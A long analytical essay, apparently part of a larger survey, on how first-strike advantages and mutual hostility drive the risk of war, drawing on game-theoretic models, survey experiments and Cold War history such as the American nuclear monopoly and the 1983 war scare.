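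The inability to make a binding promise can also cause war before a new weapon is ready. Powell (2006) showed that pre-emptive attacks and preventive war share the same basic mechanism. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a weakening state fights because its rival will be able to demand much more once it is stronger and cannot credibly promise not to. The weakening state may fight for this reason even if it does not expect an attack. A state could have this motive while its rival was still developing a decisive weapon.

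Fearon doubts that real states often reach the extreme case in which no bargain can hold. Even the leaders of 1914, who exaggerated the value of striking first, did not think that one side would attack however they settled their disputes. He points out that they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse. When only a few divisions of the stakes will keep the peace, states that are bluffing or misjudging each other are more likely to miss them.

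The point that rivals have lived in peace with the same weapons is a good objection to blaming old technology for a new war. It is weaker against a technology that arrives suddenly, because rivals would have no record of living with it in peace.

### Secrecy and haste

Stephen Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that an advantage to moving first, whether by mobilizing or striking, does much of its harm before anyone decides to attack. He thinks such advantages, real or imagined, plausibly contributed to about seven major wars since 1740.

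Some of the dangers Van Evera lists are familiar temptations to attack for gain or out of fear. Hitler invaded Norway in 1940 largely because he expected a British landing there. In 1967 the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, argued that it would be fatal to let Egypt attack first, and Israel struck the next day. But Van Evera found only one case, and a weak one, of the spiral in Schelling's burglar story.

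He considers secrecy the greatest danger. A state that needs surprise to win cannot say clearly what it would fight over, because the warning would let its opponent prepare or strike first. The strategist Herman Kahn observed that an ultimatum set to expire at noon might bring an attack at eleven. Jervis replied that this is true only where it is better to strike first. Where defence has the advantage, a state can safely give a clear warning.

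China faced this problem in the autumn of 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards its border. Its army could defeat them only by surprise. A plain threat might have stopped the advance, but if the Americans kept coming, China might have lost the surprise it needed to win. Between 13 October and its massive attack on 26 November, China published one oblique warning and issued no ultimatum. It also told some of its soldiers that the Chinese force was much smaller than it was, then ordered them to surrender so that they would mislead American interrogators. The deception worked, but it also encouraged American leaders to pursue the conquest of North Korea, which now looked easy, and so helped to bring on the war with China they had hoped to avoid.

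Secrecy can also hide a government's mistakes from its own officials. The Japanese navy did not tell the country's top decision-making body about its plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Some of the officials who were not told said after the war that they would have opposed it.

States that act in haste have less time to correct mistaken beliefs. In 1967 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, believed that the United States would make Israel return any land it took, as it had a decade earlier. Israel attacked before the Americans could tell him otherwise. A first-strike advantage can also make a state afraid to defend itself. Stalin left Soviet border fortifications unmanned in 1941 to avoid provoking Germany, which made the German invasion easier.

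Van Evera allows that a first-strike advantage can sometimes help prevent war. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop an invasion of Western Europe, and the threat was more believable if the United States would gain something by striking first. This may have helped prevent a smaller war, but he found no other example of a first-strike advantage used this way.

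His account strengthens the case against offensive technology because it doesn't require Fearon's extreme condition, a first-move advantage large enough to rule out every bargain. Even a smaller advantage could give states reason to hide the facts they need to find a bargain.

### Unequal strength and very strong offence

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) found that giving one side much more power to attack can sometimes reduce the danger, which suggests that the danger doesn't come simply from the power to attack. In their model, two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. They may attack for gain (the predatory motive) or because waiting would leave them worse off if the other side attacked (the pre-emptive motive).

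If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The result changes if each has a slightly different estimate of the value of peace. Neither can then be sure what the other will do, and the pre-emptive motive matters even when both estimates are very accurate. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the value of a successful surprise attack, W the value of a war in which both attack at once, and S the value of being attacked while peaceful. If V is greater than F for both groups, peace can last when

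(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

Suppose that V is 10 and that two equal groups each have F at 8, W at 3 and S at 0. The left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so they fight, although both value peace more than a successful attack. Now suppose one group becomes much stronger, so that its F rises to 9 and the weaker group's falls to 4. The timing of an attack also matters less, so W − S falls to 1 for both. The left side is now 6 and the right side is 1. Peace can last because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack by the weaker one, which would gain little from it.

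The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive, because the stronger group would attack for gain if its F rose above 10. The result also doesn't apply to every unequal pair of nuclear powers. A country with many powerful but exposed missiles is weak only if it waits to be attacked, so it has a strong motive to strike first, which inequality is supposed to remove.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that giving both sides more weapons can make peace easier or harder to keep. In their model, extremely destructive weapons deter war because, with large enough arsenals, it makes little difference who attacks first. Less destructive weapons, such as semi-automatic guns, may increase the danger if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons help keep the peace only while neither side can safely strike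 first.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, accept that offensive advantage makes war more likely, but dispute that a larger advantage always leaves states worse off. In their model, two states choose how much to spend on arms, observe each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. The attacker's chance of winning is mA/(mA + D), where A is the attacker's arms, D is the defender's and m is the advantage of attack. If m is 3 and the forces are equal, the attacker wins three times in four.

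States do best when defence is very strong, because small forces can then deter an attack. As attack gets stronger relative to defence (as m rises), they have to spend more on deterrence, until no affordable force is enough and they fight. The worst results come when attack and defence are roughly balanced, because a bigger army then makes the most difference and wars are long. As attack gets stronger still, who attacks matters more than the size of the armies, so states spend less on arms and wars end sooner. In the model, each military operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, so a war takes two operations on average when m is 1, but only about 1.1 when m is 9.

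One example offered for this view is the unification of Japan. Warlords fought one another there for more than a century, partly because none could conquer and hold much territory. Permanent armies and siege cannon changed this in the late 1500s, and a long peace followed once one ruler controlled the country.

This is a reason to define "worse" carefully, but it offers little reassurance about a safe first strike. The improvement arises because one state eliminates the other and no longer has to arm against it. The model gives the loser a value of zero from then on and does not count its dead separately. The result also fails where war is so destructive that even certain victory would not be worth it, as between countries with second-strike capabilities. Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often expected easy victories that did not come, and say that states would do better to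 unite voluntarily.

A simpler version of their model shows that technology alone cannot always explain whether states go to war. When attack has the advantage but both states would still prefer peace to attacking a peaceful rival, peace and simultaneous attack are both stable outcomes. Each state attacks if it expects the other to attack and otherwise holds back, so the same weapons can lead to either outcome.

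### Judging the balance before a war

The theory is hard to use as a warning if nobody can tell whether attack or defence has the advantage until the fighting starts. Scholars do not agree on what to measure. Bressler and colleagues collected definitions that include how easily an army can take territory, whether particular weapons favour attack or defence, and how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defence. Some writers count only technology, while others include geography and how armies plan to fight. They also disagree about whether to assess single campaigns or whole wars.

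The fall of France in 1940 shows how comparing only weapons can miss differences in how armies organise them. Germany put nearly all its armour into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, whereas France spread more of its tanks among infantry units. States can also dispute whether forces are offensive or defensive. Jervis notes that Germany claimed in 1932 that French forts were offensive.

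Jervis acknowledged that, between offence and defence, there is "no simple way to determine which is dominant". Before the First World War, European leaders expected attack to have the advantage, and before the Second they expected defence to have it. They were wrong both times. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Later work cast doubt on this, and by 1978 Jervis thought no firm judgment was possible.

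The historical record also poses a problem for the theory. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) cites Fearon's argument that the frequency of war over broad historical periods runs counter to the theory's predictions. If leaders act on their beliefs about weapons, and those beliefs are often wrong, the true balance between offence and defence may have had little effect on their decisions.

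Van Evera accepts much of this and defends a revised form of the theory. He thinks large first-move advantages and easy conquest are rare in the modern world, so the real balance explains only a moderate amount of war. But governments often believe that such advantages exist and adopt dangerous policies as a result. He therefore expects beliefs about the balance to explain far more war, and he thinks these beliefs are easier to change than the balance itself.

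The reply is convincing as an account of past wars, but it gives up part of the original claim. Leaders can fear an advantage that does not exist, or miss one that does, as Jervis thought they did in the 1950s. A new technology that does not work could therefore still be dangerous if a government believed that its rival could use it to carry out a safe first strike. The rival might find this belief hard to correct. To prove that it could not find the other side's submarines, for example, it would have to reveal what its sensors can do, which is one of the things states have most reason to keep secret.

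## The case that hostility drives the danger

A government that believes another state could disarm it must also judge whether that state would want to. Bostrom says that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the states involved regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. These neighbours do not expect to fight each other, so if Sweden acquired a new weapon, Finland would be unlikely to consider attacking first. If he is right, a technology that rewards striking first is dangerous mainly between states that already distrust each other.

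The political scientist Alexander Wendt had made a similar argument about existing weapons in *Constructing International Politics* (1995). Five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, he wrote, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Wendt is a constructivist, who thinks states' fears and interests depend on how they have come to understand each other as well as on their material power. He describes the security dilemma as a relationship between states so distrustful that they assume the worst about each other's intentions. Its opposite is a security community, whose members trust one another to settle disputes without war.

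The British example explains well why Americans fear one country more than another. It gives less support to Wendt's broader claim that material capabilities explain nothing by themselves. Americans would presumably worry more about 500 North Korean weapons than about five, and more still if those weapons could destroy American missiles in their silos.

### One alert, two levels of suspicion

Schelling's model can show how hostility and weapons combine if hostility is read as a higher estimate of the attack probability, P. With the strike value, h, at 0.9, peace survives only if P is below 0.1. Reading hostility this way is an interpretation of the model, because Schelling treats P as known and includes accidents in it as well as malice.

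Suppose a state's sensors give an ambiguous alert 90 percent of the time when a rival is planning to attack and 20 percent of the time when it is not. A suspicious state starts with the belief that there is a 5 percent chance of a planned attack. In 1,000 such situations, it would expect 50 planned attacks, which would set off 45 alerts, and 950 cases with no planned attack, which would set off 190. Only 45 of the 235 alerts would be real, so an alert raises the state's estimate from 5 percent to about 19 percent. That is above the 10 percent limit, so the state attacks. In about four out of five such cases, the rival was not planning to attack.

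A more trusting state begins with a suspicion of 0.5 percent. The same alert raises this to only about 2 percent, so the state waits. Both states have the same weapons and sensors and reason in the same way. With these figures, a state waits if its suspicion before the alert is below about 2.4 percent.

The weapons still matter because they set the limit. The table compares the two states under three limits: 50 percent when h is 0.5, 10 percent when h is 0.9, and about 1 percent when h is 0.9 and the victim of a surprise attack loses ten times as much.

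| Suspicion before the alert | Suspicion after the alert | Limit of 50 percent | Limit of 10 percent | Limit of about 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 percent | Waits | Attacks | Attacks even without an alert |
| 0.5 percent | 2 percent | Waits | Waits | Attacks |

Hostility decides the outcome only when the limit is 10 percent. At 50 percent the weapons are safe enough that even the suspicious state waits, and at 1 percent they are so dangerous that the trusting state attacks as well. To wait through an alert at the 1 percent limit, a state's suspicion before the alert would have to be below about one in 400. Finland and Sweden probably trust each other that much, but two rivals whose relations had merely improved might not.

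Hostility could also affect h. A government that hates its rival may value victory more, or value peace with that rival less, and either would lower the level of risk at which it chooses to attack.

### How rivals misread each other

Much of the argument depends on why governments suspect each other. A government often cannot tell whether its rival is a security seeker, which wants only to keep what it has, or a greedy state, which would expand even if it felt safe. Both may build the same weapons and make the same threats.

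In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis gives the Soviet army in Europe as an example. Soviet leaders needed a large army to control their allies in Eastern Europe, but the one they kept there was larger than that task required and was organized to attack. Jervis sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950. Western leaders had to assume the worst, so the United States built more nuclear weapons and planned more ways of using them in a European war, which threatened the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, eventually saw that a defensive posture would reassure the West. His predecessors had kept the offensive one mainly because few civilian leaders knew much about it and those at the top did not want to challenge the military.

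According to Jervis, the evidence suggests that fear of falling behind drove both superpowers' nuclear programmes after the mid-1960s. Yet each tended to misread the other's programme as an attempt to gain political leverage through superiority.

A government is more likely to make this mistake if it thinks its own good intentions are obvious, a habit Jervis had already noticed when he wrote about submarines. Such a government finds it hard to believe that a rival is arming out of fear, so it concludes that the likely reason is ambition.

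Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy rival would arm nine times out of ten. If the government accepts that it may look frightening, it might expect a peaceful rival to arm eight times out of ten. Seeing the rival arm then raises its suspicion only to about 22 percent. But if the government thinks that nobody could reasonably fear it, it might expect a peaceful rival to arm only one time in ten. The same build-up then raises its suspicion to about 69 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government's view of itself can affect its suspicion more than anything its rival has done.

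Suspicion of this kind can survive friendly behaviour. Jervis notes that states in a security dilemma are likely to suspect that a friendly gesture is meant to lower their guard. They also fear that their own reasonableness will look like weakness. Joseph Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union could achieve nothing serious with the United States and Britain if it showed uncertainty. Stalin took this tough line partly because he felt that the Soviet Union was weak, and it probably increased Western fear and hostility.

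Hostility can also give rivals more to fight about. In a doctoral dissertation, Dreyer (2008) studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors. He argued that a rivalry may begin with a single dispute, but others tend to accumulate because each side comes to see the other as an enemy. With more at stake, both become more willing to accept the harm a war would do them. He found that an accumulation of disputes tended to go with armed conflict.

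Wendt argues that if states create a security dilemma by treating each other as threats, they may be able to weaken it by behaving differently, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s. He calls the Cold War a structure of shared knowledge that was "over" once the great powers stopped acting on it. Both sides still had thousands of nuclear weapons then, which is good evidence that relations matter. But both could also have retaliated after a nuclear first strike, so the episode is weak evidence of whether better relations could have kept the peace if either side had been able to disarm the other. Wendt also accepts that states may be unable to escape a security dilemma once they have created it.

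### Wars between established rivals

If hostility matters this much, wars should be concentrated among states that already see each other as enemies, and the historical record fits this prediction. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008) examined 173 strategic rivalries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and concluded that antagonism within a fairly small set of states accounts for much of the pattern of international conflict. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2009) counts strategic rivals on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816 (77 percent), and in 41 of the 47 wars in the twentieth century (87 percent).

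The share depends on how one defines a rival. The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries* reports that over half of wars since 1815 were between "enduring rivals". Scholars usually reserve that term for states with a long record of confrontations, which excludes pairs that distrusted each other but had clashed only a few times. Even this lower figure is high, because rivals are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs of states. Today's roughly 190 states form almost 18,000 pairs, though most of these are too far apart or too weak to fight each other.

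Democracies rarely if ever fight one another, so another way to test the argument is to compare the effect of rivalry with that of regime type. Rasler and Thompson (2001), in *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem*, did this for major powers between 1816 and 1992. Rivalry made militarized disputes and wars more likely, and shared democracy made them less likely. Rivalry was the better predictor of conflict, but its advantage shrank over time. The two together predicted conflict better than either did alone.

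These studies show a strong association between rivalry and war, but cannot show that mistaken suspicion causes wars. Two states may become rivals because one really wants the other's territory, and the same ambition could cause the war. Most of the wars also had nothing to do with a disarming strike.

Although rivals fight a high share of wars, it doesn't follow that most rivalries end in war. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, writes that the odds of a rivalry ending peacefully are "little better than a coin toss". Hostility therefore seems to be a serious risk factor, but many rivalries end without fighting.

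### Experiments on support for a strike

Two real countries rarely differ only in how friendly they seem. A survey experiment can come closer to that comparison by changing one fact about a country and holding the rest of the story constant. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports experiments of this kind, conducted through opinion polls in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents read about an imaginary country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy, then asked respondents whether they would support military strikes against it.

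People in both countries were substantially less willing to attack the democracy. Their answers to follow-up questions suggested that this was mainly because they thought a democracy was less of a threat and because they had stronger moral objections to attacking one. Expectations about the cost of the attack or its chance of failure explained much less of the difference.

The scenario resembles a safe first strike in that the target cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is also a preventive attack, meant to stop a future danger. The result suggests that people can find the same weapons programme more or less threatening depending on who runs it, as Wendt's British example implies.

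In Schelling's terms, a lower sense of threat reduces the estimate of P, whereas moral objections to attacking reduce h by making a successful attack less valuable. A new technology could make an attack cheap and safe for the attacker without making it seem any less wrong, so some restraint between friendly countries might survive even if the fear of retaliation did not.

Critics have since argued that race explains the result, because American respondents who read the word "democracy" imagine a mostly white country and are therefore reluctant to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the critics' experiment, in which some respondents learned only whether the country was democratic and others also learned whether its population was mostly white. Democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the story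 didn't mention race, and by 0.25 points when it did. The difference between the two effects could easily have arisen by chance. Describing the country as mostly white had no statistically clear effect of its own.

A second, larger survey by the critics gave them slightly more support. The effect of democracy looked weaker when the country was mostly non-white, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Tomz and Weeks also looked at an earlier survey that had asked people to guess the racial make-up of the imaginary country. Only 16 percent thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy, so race is unlikely to account for most of the original finding. Later experiments in many other countries have also found that people are less willing to attack democracies.

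The experiments support the argument only indirectly. Democracy is a rough stand-in for friendship, since two democracies can distrust each other and a democracy can be allied with a dictatorship. The respondents were also members of the public answering questions about an imaginary country, and they did not have to monitor a warning screen or fear being destroyed within the hour.

### When suspicion is justified

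The main objection to this argument is that hostility may be a reasonable response to a real danger. Political scientists such as Randall Schweller stress that some states are greedy. A government that suspects such a state has not misunderstood it, and would only be easier to attack if it became less suspicious. The distinction between greedy states and security seekers is also blurry. Jervis points out that few states are completely satisfied, and that almost all will try to improve their position if they can do so safely and with little effort. He would call a state aggressive only if it is willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand.

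John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, goes further and argues that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, so the problem would remain even if every state were peaceful. Wendt accepts the uncertainty but thinks much less follows from it, because war can be possible without being likely. He writes that he can't be certain he will be safe when he walks to class, yet he doesn't treat everyone he passes as an attacker.

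This is a good answer where a mistake would be survivable, but it weakens as the potential harm from a mistake grows. In the alert example, a 2 percent chance of attack was tolerable under a 10 percent limit but not under a 1 percent limit. A safe first strike could make governments take seriously small doubts that they can now ignore. Wendt's argument is stronger for very close allies, whose estimates of each other's hostility may be low enough to stay below even a strict limit.

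Jervis also notes that a state that is sure its neighbour is peaceful today cannot rule out that the neighbour will become aggressive later, which matters most for preventive attacks. Finland and Sweden have lived with this uncertainty, but neither has had to consider whether a future government of the other might be able to destroy it without retaliation.

Wendt accepts that some states are greedy, but argues that the damage they can do depends on relations among the others. If satisfied states trust each other, they can act together against an aggressor, as they did in the Gulf War of 1991. If they are divided or naive, the aggressor will prosper and everyone will become more suspicious. But such collective action takes time. Iraq's opponents had months to assemble their forces, whereas a successful disarming strike might be over before the victim's allies had agreed on a response.

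### Fear and ambition in the Cold War

It is still hard to say how far fear drove the two superpowers in the Cold War and how far ambition did, even after decades of study and the opening of some archives on both sides. Jervis set out what the evidence should look like if the conflict had been mainly a security dilemma. Both sides would have regretted the conflict and welcomed ways to stabilize it. They would have passed up chances to expand unless they thought expansion vital to their safety. The main obstacle to settling their disputes would have been the fear of being cheated, so each would have given up much of the struggle if it could have read the other's secret files.

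The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how further questions about motives can change whether a crisis seems to come from fear or hostility. Americans had misjudged the pace of the Soviet missile programme, and Soviet leaders had exaggerated the danger to Cuba and to their own country. These errors make the crisis look like a misunderstanding between two frightened powers. But Nikita Khrushchev's aim looks offensive if, as some later research indicates, he wanted the protection against an American first strike that missiles in Cuba offered so that he could put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin.

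Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared so much about West Berlin mainly because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, limit American subversion in Eastern Europe and prop up the East German government. These aims were largely defensive, and agreements in the 1970s met most of them without much harm to vital American interests. If Jervis is right, greater understanding could have prevented both the missile crisis and the conflict over Berlin.

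Stalin's conduct is harder to explain as the result of misunderstanding. He was willing to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea when he saw an opportunity, and he held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. Security may still have been his main goal, but Jervis finds it hard to see what would have made him feel secure, short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and a continent that largely deferred to Moscow. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so friendlier relations would have threatened his rule.

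His successors were less fearful of war, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not imposing its policy on other states, and that communism would triumph as people chose it. Kennedy replied that small groups without popular support were seizing power in countries associated with the United States and then siding with Moscow. He had good reason to hear a threat in what Khrushchev could regard as a prediction about history.

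American leaders would happily have kept the world as it was after 1945. Because they thought this impossible, they often tried to weaken the Soviet Union by means such as covert action and psychological warfare. Jervis concludes that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". An observer in Moscow could not easily have told this policy apart from one driven by greed.

Jervis thinks the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma, especially in the arms race after the mid-1960s, but that its root was at best a clash between two social systems. He doubts that even the best diplomacy could have ended it before Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a struggle between classes. Yet the Soviet archives open when he wrote had revealed no serious plan for a first strike against the United States. The hostility was therefore partly well founded, but the fear of a surprise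 attack seems to have been largely mistaken. Jervis adds that even complete records might not show how either side would have responded to a more peaceful rival.

This history supports the view that hostility mattered, but it gives reason to doubt that better understanding alone would have removed it. The two sides wanted different kinds of world, and each understood the other's aims well enough to dislike them.

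### What each diagnosis would call for

If a rival is a security seeker that has misread the situation, restraint and reassurance may work. A state can make its forces plainly defensive, return friendly moves and show that it doesn't threaten the rival's vital interests. If the rival is greedy, the same policy is dangerous, because the rival will take each concession and seek another. The state does better to show that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

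Some rivals want only security and still cannot be reassured. Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat, thought revolutionary governments were often like this, because they felt too insecure for any promise to satisfy them. Jervis warns that although such a state has defensive motives, trying to conciliate it can be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but circumstances prevent them from being safe. Two states that each feel safe only with the larger army are in this position. So are two states with a technology that makes both vulnerable, however well they understand each other. Better communication can't help such states much. They need to change their weapons or what they require of those weapons. Jervis thinks the superpowers came within reach of mutual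 security in nuclear arms only when each became willing to give up hope of superiority in return for arrangements that kept the other from gaining it.

For much of the Cold War, neither government had to be certain whether the danger came from hostility or fear. A force that could survive an attack would deter a greedy rival, and it also gave its owner less reason to strike first out of fear. A safe first strike would remove this protection, and each government would have to act on its best guess about the other's motives. Historians still disagree about what those motives were in the Cold War, even with the archives open.

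## The case that leaders rarely strike first out of fear

The arguments from technology and from hostility both assume that a government will attack if it is frightened enough. Some political scientists doubt this. They accept that Schelling's reasoning is valid in theory, but note that governments have often feared an attack and very rarely started a war because of it.

A leader who strikes first accepts the certain harm of a war to avoid one that might never have come. In *Striking First*, Richard Betts (2003) therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to attack. A rival's preparations rarely show whether it means to attack or is afraid. Betts knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from starting a war it thought necessary, but looking like the aggressor can still hurt a government. In October 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, learned hours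 in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She decided not to strike first, largely because she feared losing American support.

### How often fear has started a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected its enemy to attack soon. Only three met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. He thought other motives also mattered in all three.

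The best case for striking first was Israel's in 1967. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea, and Arab leaders were talking of war. Israel had to call up its reserves to match Arab numbers, and keeping so many people away from their jobs for long risked economic collapse. Betts considers this the only pre-emptive war that was clearly right.

In 1950 China's leaders feared, probably wrongly, that American forces would turn on China once they reached the Yalu River, on the Korean border. Betts thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have done so. In 1914 the great powers' plans relied on mobilizing fast and attacking, so once one of them began to mobilize, the others felt they had to follow or leave themselves and their allies exposed. Germany's plan required it to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilizing, which left almost no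 time for diplomacy.

Van Evera also thinks a first-move advantage helped cause the war of 1914. Reiter treats that war as a rare exception, but Van Evera uses it to test his theory that war is far more likely when leaders believe conquest is easy. He finds that the main parts of the theory hold up. In his account, this belief also leads governments to expand to protect themselves, and to act first so that their rivals have to accept the result, so fear of an imminent attack is only part of the danger.

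Van Evera links seven wars to first-move advantages, including all three of Reiter's. Of the other four, the War of the Austrian Succession began in 1740, outside Reiter's period, and Hitler's attack on Norway was part of a larger war. The real disagreement is over the remaining two, the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973. Reiter leaves them out because he does not think the attackers were mainly trying to forestall an imminent attack. Van Evera includes them because he requires only that the advantage of surprise contributed to the war. They agree that two states have hardly ever frightened each other into war in the way the burglar story suggests.

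A broader count gives a much higher figure. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) used databases that record who attacked first in 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and which states wanted to change the status quo. He assumed that a state satisfied with the status quo had felt threatened if it attacked a dissatisfied one. Such attacks began 15 of the wars, or 19 percent. Another 11 wars were harder to classify because both sides wanted change or neither did.

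Lindley then found that attackers in the 15 clear cases held about 45 percent of the two sides' combined power on average, whereas dissatisfied states that attacked satisfied ones held about 70 percent. This suggests that the attackers in the clear cases did not choose their moment freely. From the same figures, he estimated that eight of the 11 doubtful wars were also pre-emptive or preventive, bringing the total to 23, or 29 percent.

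The method is crude. It counts the Vietnam War, for example, because North Vietnam wanted to change the status quo and the United States made the first large attack. It also cannot separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, since the databases do not record how close a threat was. If most of the 23 wars were preventive, Lindley's figure is compatible with Reiter's. Betts thinks preventive wars are common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give, and Van Evera links nine major wars since 1756 to real or imagined shifts in power. The record is therefore good evidence that sudden panic rarely starts wars, but much weaker evidence that fear of a rival's future power rarely does.

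### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. This gave it the closest thing the world has seen to a one-sided safe first strike, because the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. American officials also knew that their lead would not last, which gave them a motive for a preventive attack.

The best-known calls for a first strike on the Soviet Union came after the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly. Betts names Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, Senator John McClellan, and General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air Force's war college. The Air Force suspended Anderson after he told a reporter in 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic sites in a week.

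Betts draws on *History and Strategy* (1991), in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials took preventive war seriously well into the Eisenhower administration. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. But the historian Gentile writes that leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because attacking first went against a strong American ideal.

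*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, says instead that such advocacy was never seriously considered. That may be true of the monopoly years, since Betts's examples come from 1950 and later. If so, Americans discussed a preventive attack most openly after the best opportunity for one had passed.

Military planners were less confident than Anderson. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948. American cities would have been safe from retaliation, but the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, including America's allies there.

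President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. Eisenhower gave it more thought, writing to his secretary of state in 1953 that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. Before approving a policy that ruled this out in 1954, he asked a group of officers what they would do after a complete victory with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

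*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States held back. The committee's estimate and Eisenhower's question suggest there were also practical doubts, some of which a more effective weapon might remove. Because the presidents had both kinds of reason, we cannot tell from their decisions whether either would have been enough alone.

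The United States kept a large nuclear lead for more than a decade after its monopoly ended. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, drew up a plan for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's small long-range force. President Kennedy asked his commanders about striking first, but they could not rule out that some Soviet weapons would survive and hit American cities. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed the United States could dominate such a war, or could safely try.

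Later events supported the decision to wait. Stalin died in 1953, within a few years of the calls to attack him. American officials also considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s President Nixon had made China a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Betts takes this as evidence that leaders can almost never know that a war is inevitable.

The American nuclear monopoly is still weak evidence that the ability to strike first safely would not lead to war. Even if the chance of an American attack had been 50 percent each year, there would have been about a 6 percent chance of four years without one. The United States also had no Soviet nuclear attack to fear until 1949, so the case is evidence about the temptation to attack a future rival, not about how two states would behave if each could disarm the other.

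### Attacks on states that cannot retaliate

Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes in weaker states. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and since June 2025 Israel and the United States have struck Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes on Iran were meant to stop it from building a nuclear weapon it did not yet have, which makes them preventive in the sense used here, although Israel called its opening attack pre-emptive. Iran fired missiles in reply, but it could not threaten either attacker with nuclear retaliation.

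These attacks show that some governments will use force against a future danger when they think they can bear the response, but they did not come from mutual fear of a disarming strike. It is less clear whether using force in this way helps those governments. Betts points out that the reactor at Osirak was not the crucial part of a weapons programme, and that Iraq developed the ability to enrich uranium within ten years of the attack. He finds it hard to tell whether the bombing delayed Iraq's programme or spurred it on.

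### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s some Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYAN, which required its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. The United States was also preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders believed these could reach Moscow within minutes and kill them before they could order retaliation. American officials said that the missiles did not have the range, so this belief may have been wrong.

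In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. He later said he had based the decision on "a guess" (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019, *Arms Races and Conflict*). Two months later NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

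Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. A 1990 review for the American president's intelligence advisory board, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles drew on Eastern European archives and found little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack during the exercise.

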